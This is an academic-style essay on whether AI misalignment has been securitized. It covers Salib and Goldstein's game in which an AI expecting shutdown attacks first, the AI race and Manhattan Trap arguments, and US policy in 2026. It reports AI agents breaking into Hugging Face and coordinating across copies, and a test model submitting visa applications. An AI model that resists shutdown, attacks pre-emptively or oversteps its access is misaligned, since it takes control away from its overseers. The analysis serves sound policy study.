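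### How treating an AI as an enemy could make it one

Deudney feared that the language of security would create enemies where there had been none. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make a related argument about AI. They consider future systems that reason strategically, have moderate power and have goals that conflict with ours. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but would face a real risk in an all-out fight.

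Under present law this system is property. Its owner will want to replace it, because an AI that shares 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals once the owner has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND report which argues that countering a rogue AI might require shutting down the global internet. An AI that expected people to act against it in this way would do best to attack first.

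They reduce the situation to a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell below gives the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, attacking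 is better than defending, and a mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided one.

A similar trap in international relations is called the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, a second state feels less safe and arms as well, and the first ends up in more danger than before. Salib and Goldstein draw on Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have most reason to act offensively when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. People might run a shutdown drill purely for defense, but an AI that expected to be shut down would have no way of knowing that. The matrix is bleaker than many security dilemmas because each side would attack even an opponent it knew to be peaceful.

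Salib and Goldstein, writing before the July intrusion, considered existing systems too weak for the game to begin, since their owners can turn them off. The July agents' behavior lends some support to one of the model's simplifications, which treats many copies of an AI as a single player if they share goals and can coordinate. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they coordinated, and some risked their own success, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the rest. This fits a model in which the group is the player better than it fits the expectation that each copy will fight for its own survival.

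Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which corporations already have, rather than trying to defeat or deter them. People might then supply an AI with computing power in return for a cancer cure, and enough such bargains would make continued peace worth more than victory. Threats, by contrast, have little force against a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable.

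To make peace a stable outcome in the matrix, trade would have to raise the payoff from mutual peace above 5,000. Peace still wouldn't be the only stable outcome, because if nothing else changed, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack. Each side would therefore need some reason to expect the other to keep the peace. A government that had publicly declared the AI an enemy would have given the AI reason to expect an attack.

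*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a milder result than Salib and Goldstein by changing the payoffs. In its game, humans who pre-empt an AI that would have cooperated are worse off, because they lose the benefits it would have brought. Conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI has nothing to lose by fighting people who trust it, but trust is the better policy if the AI would do worse by fighting than by cooperating. The two models disagree about whether an owner gains or loses by switching off a peaceful AI whose goals differ somewhat from the owner's. Software companies replace imperfect products all the time, which favours Salib and Goldstein's assumption that the owner gains.

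The main objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that trade keeps the peace only while the AI needs something from people. They concede that a sufficiently powerful system might need nothing and face no risk in attacking. Property and contract rights could even help a misaligned system reach that point by letting it buy computing power until it depended on nobody. Salib and Goldstein answer that comparative advantage may keep people useful for longer than many expect. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. But an AI with enough hardware, unlike the surgeon, can copy itself, and it might then gain more by using the land and electricity that keep people alive for more hardware. If so, the rights would keep the peace for a middle period of unknown length, and might shorten that period.

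Some experts also worry that giving AI rights would make it illegal to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another, through procedures meant to be fair, and that it places no substantive barrier to shutting down an AI that has rights. That may well be correct as law, but in Salib and Goldstein's game a shutdown counts as an attack even after a fair hearing, and a misaligned AI that knew about the off-switch would still have a reason to take control of it before humans used it.

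## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

An AI that nobody could switch off would endanger every country, including the one that built it. A government that takes this danger seriously still has to decide what it is protecting, which securitization theory calls the referent object. A government protecting its nation will worry most that another nation may get the most powerful AI first, while one protecting humanity will worry about the AI itself and may see the other nation as a partner.

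### Security above the level of the state

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, noted that the Copenhagen School had mostly studied a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups decide who their friends and enemies are, and had expected most securitization to happen there. These groups can easily present one another as threats, whereas a speaker who wants to protect individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Macrosecuritization, on behalf of a civilization or all of humanity, is therefore harder to achieve, but it can organize smaller securitizations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a global danger around which national and local ones are organized. During the Cold War, for example, a government fighting a local insurgency could present it as one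 front in the defence of the free world or of socialism.

The Cold War also shows that a referent object can be larger than a state and still leave out half the world, since each side was protecting a way of life from the other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report Buzan and Wæver's view that states and civilizations last longer as referent objects than humanity does, perhaps because a definite opponent strengthens people's sense of belonging. Schmitt observed that humanity has no such opponent, though people could come to see an AI as one.

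In *Existential security*, the Canadian scholar Nathan Sears (2020) tried to work out a security policy for humanity, with humankind as the referent object and its survival as the core value. He was concerned with dangers that arise from human activity and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Under his policy, states would still do much of the protecting, alongside global institutions, but they would rely on mutual restraint and resilience, and they would plan for future generations as well as the present one. Sears thought that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

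### Why states fail to protect humanity

In his doctoral dissertation, completed shortly before his death in March 2023, Sears asked why states so seldom behave this way. He called the usual outcome macrosecuritization failure. In such a failure, someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove or adequately reduce the danger.

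Sears looked at ten cases. Four concern nuclear weapons: the international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter and the campaign to prohibit the weapons. Two concern the climate: global warming and the later "climate emergency". The other four are biological weapons, the ozone hole, biodiversity loss and AI. He studied three cases at length: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

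Sears's explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Nobody has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each of them, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. Sears thought that three conditions decide which side prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much influence interested domestic groups have over the government, and what political leaders believe about the threats they face. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear another state more than they fear the common danger.

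The attempt to control atomic energy is the clearest example. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the subject. In March an American committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan, and on 14 June Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). This was a nearly pure macrosecuritizing move, because he was asking states to give up part of their sovereignty so that humanity could survive.

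Baruch had added two conditions to the committee's proposal: no great power could veto penalties for cheating, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying their stocks. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Truman told Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, never accepted the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

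Others explain this failure differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that a system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that humanity has unlimited time. Anyone who says that time may run out therefore challenges the system, and its officials learn to treat the danger as something people can live with indefinitely. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, points to disagreement about the danger. A year after Hiroshima, people disputed whether the bomb threatened all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Such disagreement is even easier over misalignment, which has not yet caused destruction on that scale.

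International action to protect the ozone layer has been a major success. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century and was later tightened to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1987, which was no doubt easier because neither country's use of these gases posed much of a military threat to the other.

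It is less clear whether macrosecuritization produced the Montreal Protocol. States negotiated, ratified and amended it by ordinary procedure, which fits Levy's view that treating ozone loss as an ordinary health hazard helped. The case shows that rival powers can remove a shared danger when doing so does little to weaken their positions against each other. It provides less evidence about whether they would break rules to do so, and the atomic case suggests that they would not remove the danger at all if its source were also a weapon.

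### Aschenbrenner and the national frame

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. He expected it within the decade and wanted the American government to take charge of building it and stay ahead of China. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, replied a few weeks later that this kind of argument had defeated past attempts to protect humanity.

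Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one unambiguously refers to the danger that AI poses to the human species. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary might steal an AI capable of doing AI research. He often spoke of protecting the free world as well as the United States, but Futerman thought the two would be much the same in practice, as they had been in the Cold War.

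A word count is crude evidence, because a writer can worry about humanity without using the word, and Aschenbrenner gave a whole chapter to the problem of controlling superintelligence. His reason for wanting a lead matters more. He argued that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety at the critical point and still be ahead, whereas a country one or two months ahead could not. On this view, staying ahead of China is the way to protect humanity, if the technical problem of control can be solved in the time gained, as he believed it could.

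Futerman doubted that a country leading in AI would use its lead to slow down for safety. To do so, it would have to stop treating supremacy as a matter of survival just when it had achieved it. Once officials accept that the nation's survival depends on having the best AI, they will spend whatever it takes and regard caution as a risk. The rival government will do the same, and the two will be caught in a security dilemma. A race can start or continue even without a serious competitor. American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when the United States was ahead, and the Manhattan Project went on building the bomb after the German effort had failed.

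He also objected that Aschenbrenner was forecasting something his essay might help bring about. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words. But if superintelligence requires a vast government project, governments can delay it by not starting one, and they are unlikely to start one unless somebody persuades them that the nation's survival is at stake. This argument fails if private companies can pay for the work themselves.

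### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that a race is self-defeating if both are true.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require a way to disable its nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as an existential threat and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but the electricity, equipment and people involved would make that very hard. Its rivals might also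 hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Good protection against spies would give rivals more reason to bomb the project, because they could not steal the technology.

In one war game about an AI race, players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would make war more likely in a Taiwan Strait crisis.

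A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance that it would fail, but they point out that a system able to overwhelm any army would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. They also argue that the system could give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for other states to catch up, and such rapid growth would leave researchers the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control, whoever ran the system would gain enormous power at home, which might destroy the democracy that the country had raced to defend.

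The argument works best against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up, so there is less to gain from winning and less reason for a pre-emptive attack. A government might also race for profit or an ordinary military edge, without believing either assumption. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, though in practice the same laboratories might do both.

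Katzke and Futerman also correct Sears's view that states concerned with survival ought to put threats to humanity first, since no state can outlive the human species. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate America. The government regards all these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead and accepts a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. This is rational from the state's point of view. An agreement that reduced the risk from China to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the government cared no more about humanity than before.

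They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather hold back but each will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### An illustration with two states

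Nobody knows the quantities that determine whether a real race is a trust dilemma, but an example with invented numbers can show which of them matter. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or hold back. If a catastrophe happens, each state loses 100. If only one state races, it wins and gains 10, while the other loses 15. If both race, they finish level, and neither gains or loses anything apart from the risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both hold back and 20 per cent if both race.

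The remaining variable is the chance of catastrophe when only one state races. The table shows one state's expected payoff with this chance set at 10 per cent and at 15 per cent.

| Risk if only one races | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | −2 | −25 |
| 10% | Race | 0 | −20 |
| 15% | Hold back | −2 | −30 |
| 15% | Race | −5 | −20 |

At 10 per cent, a state that races alone gains 10 but has an expected loss of 10 from the risk of catastrophe, so it ends up at 0, which is better than the −2 it gets if both hold back. If its rival races, a state that holds back loses 15 by losing the race and another 10 from the risk, which leaves it at −25, while racing leaves it at −20. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get −20 each, although both would get −2 if they held back.

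At 15 per cent, racing alone is worth −5 and mutual restraint is worth −2, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. It will still race if its rival does. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The change comes at 12 per cent, where the two payoffs are equal.

Even then restraint is not guaranteed. With the risk at 15 per cent, a state does better to hold back only if it is at least 77 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the harm from losing the race were 40 instead of 15, it would need to be 92 per cent sure. And if winning alone were worth 20 instead of 10, the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The choice of referent object affects how large these harms and risks seem. A speaker who tells the nation that it cannot survive a Chinese victory makes losing seem worse, while one who persuades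 it that superintelligence may escape anyone's control makes racing alone seem riskier. Governments act on the figures they believe, so if the true risk is 15 per cent and both think it is 10, they will race.

A decisive military advantage increases both the prize and the risk, and Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only if the risk grows faster. They give good reasons to think it does, but an official who thinks the control problem is nearly solved will not be convinced.

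### Whether a national frame can protect everyone

One weakness in the case against national securitization is its use of Sears's definition, by which macrosecuritization has failed only if states have done too little about the danger. It is therefore nearly circular to argue that national securitization is bad for dealing with the danger because it leads to macrosecuritization failure. When a reader objected to this, Futerman agreed that he had put it badly. He said the claim to test was whether national securitization causes the failure, and that he could imagine states acting effectively even if macrosecuritization had failed.

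That claim is hard to test. The ten cases are not fully independent, since several concern the same weapons or the same climate. Rivalry may also lead governments both to talk about the nation and to reject agreements, in which case persuading them to talk about humanity may change very little. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had reasons to distrust each other in 1946 regardless of how Baruch presented his plan.

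Another reply is that an agreement on behalf of humanity will not happen. Some readers who accepted much of what Futerman said about races still sided with Aschenbrenner, because they thought only national security officials had enough influence to get anything done. Futerman answered that a halt to the most advanced AI would affect far fewer people than deep cuts in carbon emissions would, and that AI companies would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did because they have publicly admitted that their products might cause human extinction. But a company can admit the danger and still say that the safest course is for it to build the technology first. Futerman's better answer is that governments have other options if macrosecuritization fails, such as tightening security at AI companies through ordinary politics.

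Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who also classify *Situational Awareness* as national securitization, question whether the choice is as stark as Sears made it. Using a distinction from Buzan and Wæver, they say that the linkage between national and global securitization is positive when states see the same thing as the threat, and negative when they see each other as the threat. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. These measures would make people everywhere safer, even though the government adopted them to protect its own citizens.

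They offer biological weapons as a precedent. States first gave up their own programmes for national security and only then negotiated a ban. The United States renounced its programme in 1969, partly to discourage its adversaries from acquiring such weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Sears too counted this as at least a partial success. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. National self-interest was enough to make the Americans stop, but it did not help them find out whether anyone else had. If the same happened with superintelligence in the illustration above, the state that held back while its rival raced would be in the worst position in the table.

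A government can also do some good while thinking only of its rival. If the United States made AI companies guard their models more closely to keep China from copying them, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal. Tighter security does less about misalignment, because a well-guarded model can still be misaligned. A positive linkage for misalignment requires a government to regard loss of control, including by its own companies, as a threat to the nation. It would then have a selfish reason to test and contain its own systems and to want other governments to do the same.

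On this view, the threat a government names matters more than whom it says it is protecting. Lewis-Jones reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. He wants security policy to put the survival of humanity first, but thinks this can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears's alternative also has a political danger. Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that someone has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and what may be done to protect it. In a world of unequal states, a few powerful governments and the experts around them are likely to make those decisions, and they may pursue their own interests in the name of everyone. Empires have used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to justify a great deal of violence, often against people they did not count as fully human.

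Hobson and Corry also worry about scale. A national emergency stops at the border, and people can sometimes leave. An emergency that covers the whole planet, and distant risks as well as immediate threats, has no obvious limit on the surveillance or policing it might justify. They also doubt that security thinking, which developed around the sovereign state, can be applied to humanity without carrying over many of the state's features, such as secrecy and the exclusion of outsiders.

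This is a reason to ask who would benefit from a measure and who would have a say in it. A global ban on training more powerful AI systems might protect everyone while leaving the countries that already had the best ones permanently ahead. Other governments would be right to point this out. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan, which was presented as protecting humanity but would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs for the time being.

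## Whether misalignment has been securitized so far

The best-known warning that AI could destroy humanity is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It urged the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This was much less than Bernard Baruch had asked for when he told governments exactly what he wanted them to give up. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

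Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this sentence as macrosecuritization based on a threat, because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and places AI beside dangers that have led governments to take exceptional measures. This classification is generous, although the sentence was a securitizing move, since influential speakers said that humanity's survival was at stake. They did not mention misalignment, and someone who feared that terrorists would design a virus with AI could sign as readily as someone who feared a system nobody could switch off. They also set no deadline and asked for no particular measure, so there was nothing for an audience to authorize. The stated aim in their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion", which in Hansen's terms is politicizing an issue.

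Some critics rejected the warning but still wanted governments to act. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whose author thought the existential danger was fictional and asked for regulation of the real risks instead.

### What American texts presented as the danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for securitizing language in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the press. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each occurred.

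The November 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, differs sharply from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

| Code | Commission's report | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% of codings | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the commission's report. They conclude that the commission presented a threat with a hostile power behind it, while Biden's order is closer to riskification. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. They consider this requirement normal politics because makers of drugs and aircraft have similar duties.

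Neither document offers much evidence that officials had securitized misalignment. The commission worried about a rival state. The passage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote from Biden's order lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks, and mentions the opacity of AI systems only as something that makes those risks harder to address.

Scientists were more likely to speak for humanity. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, warned of catastrophic or even existential risks and asked for research and an international system of governance. Across the whole corpus, the code "catastrophic" occurs with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". This suggests that separate groups discussed catastrophe and militarization, though "control" is a loose label that could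 also cover export controls.

The study covers one country and a few texts, none later than 2024. Most of the threat language dates from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, so it is hard to tell whether the kind of institution or the president in office explains the difference. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call their evidence on this point inconclusive. Above all, counting codes measures what speakers said, not whether any audience accepted it.

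### The alarms of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, speakers could cite a real incident instead of hypothetical ones, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Speakers now named several different dangers, and the responses varied with the danger named.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Danger named | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and November | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Anthropic slowed some of its own work |
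| 23 September and 2 December | Senator Bernie Sanders | AI escaping human control, along with harm to jobs, privacy and democracy | No law; he plans to try again in January |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Failures in the companies' own controls | A voluntary accord |
| October | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Falling behind America's adversaries | A task force with 120 days to report |
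| 5 November | Justice Department | Misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters | A second task force |
| 16 November | Commerce Department | Chinese access to restricted chips | A binding interim rule |

No measure in the table suspended a law or a constitutional right.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control first among the risks, ahead of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He also warned that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers, so misalignment was only part of his argument.

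Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay.

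A precaution that a company takes without claiming an emergency is close to riskification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to write his principles into law because voluntary steps will not bind everyone. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

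The leading AI companies are one audience for the warning, and they have largely accepted it, unsurprisingly, since their own chiefs are giving it. But a company doesn't need permission to delay its own product, so their acceptance doesn't authorize anything. It is also partial, since UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. UA.News also reports that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation less than two weeks before the essay, so investors and rivals may wonder whether it wants rules that would slow its competitors too. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused him of hype and of trying to capture the regulators. The delay is only six weeks, but it is some evidence of sincerity because it slows Anthropic's work.

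Sanders made a fuller securitizing move. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a new federal department (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a "national emergency" and said it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence.

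Under American law the president declares national emergencies, so Sanders's words gave the government no new powers. The House of Commons' declaration of a climate emergency in 2019 didn't either. Sanders proposed severe penalties, but he asked Congress to enact them by the usual procedure. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) also quotes him comparing AI to unsafe toys and to restaurants that make their customers sick, which are matters for ordinary inspectors. The speech claimed that AI is an existential threat and also argued for treating AI companies like any other business.

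### The White House

The most important audience for an emergency claim in the United States is the president, and Trump has not accepted the claim that misalignment is an emergency. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports his view that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. This addresses misuse but not misalignment, because there is no one to arrest when a misaligned system acts on its own. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) states that he does not share the fear of AI escaping control.

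Trump's main response to the autumn's warnings was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it.

On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton, its chairman, explained its purpose by saying that "the risk of not being first is high". In his view, being first would better prepare the United States to deal with the other risks, particularly those from its adversaries. Sears would have seen this as a case of a leader fearing another state more than the common danger. Clayton's argument resembles Aschenbrenner's, but without Aschenbrenner's promise to spend part of the lead on safety.

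The task force has still had to deal with misaligned systems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on "model control and accountability", as well as cybersecurity and biological risks. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force's own 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

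On 3 December officials met the companies again to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that by the end of the year the companies will announce how they will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also agreed to hire an external auditor by then and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. This is the clearest sign that the administration regards misalignment as a problem in its own right. It has asked the companies to manage the problem under a voluntary agreement, without claiming an emergency.

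The alarm about rogue AI also has critics in the press. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says claims of imminent attacks by rogue AI are often based more on "science-fiction anxieties" than on the real state of the technology. That suspicion was reasonable a few years ago but is hard to maintain after agents broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. Sceptics have a stronger case when they question the step from such incidents to human extinction, because no incident so far can establish that link.

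### Security agencies

The United States has begun to build the kind of daily professional routine around AI that Bigo counts as securitization. Clayton runs the intelligence community, and one of his deputies on the task force, the defence official Emil Michael, is setting up a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. The warnings would presumably cover a misaligned agent that attacks an outside company, as well as attacks by people.

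The Justice Department's own task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's founding memorandum, which is concerned with misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, spoke of "bad actors at home or abroad". Prosecutors look for people, and an AI system with aims of its own is not obviously a bad actor in the sense they need.

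Officials also acted faster when the danger involved China. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and that a week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist. The department used powers it already had, so this was not securitization by the strict standard either. But both measures were binding and came within a month of the newspaper's report. Four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the government's main instrument against misaligned agents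 was still a voluntary accord.

The evidence for routine securitization is therefore strongest for China and for misuse. For misalignment, the only evidence is a reporting system that is still being built and a request that companies monitor their own models.

### Congress and the voters

Many voters are receptive to warnings about AI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In an NBC exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

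These figures are weak evidence of concern about misalignment. A person can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many Americans oppose building near their homes. WPXI also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That is closer to concern about misalignment, but people can want this without accepting that survival is at stake and that the usual rules must be set aside.

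Congress can authorize a lot, and it has moved towards regulation. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will take majorities in January of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess why AI systems malfunction or are compromised. The leading bills would set safety standards, require independent evaluation and make companies report incidents. But WPXI found no clear consensus on which bills could become law, and members have not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Trump could also veto any bill they pass, and the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

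Congress has politicized misalignment. Members debate it openly, alongside chips, electricity prices and child protection, though one senator has described it as a national emergency.

### Other governments

Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders presented his bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes technology executives urging the UN to act. The Council could in principle have authorized measures that bind every state, but a briefing creates no obligations, and the Council's long argument over climate change suggests that a warning can be far from producing a resolution.

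After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. The American side also announced a channel for AI incidents, which could help in an accident, for example if one government mistook a runaway agent for an attack by the other. However, Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology. Neither government has accepted that humanity's survival requires it to give anything up.

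### A stricter and a looser test

Nobody has securitized misalignment by the strict test, which requires an audience with the power to suspend ordinary rules to authorize doing so. Misalignment comes closer to passing the looser test in the 1998 book, which requires only enough resonance to make emergency measures defensible, but it fails that test too. A senator can propose prison for building superintelligence, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down. But Congress cannot yet agree on compulsory incident reports, so it is unlikely to accept measures that override ordinary law, and the president opposes much milder ones.

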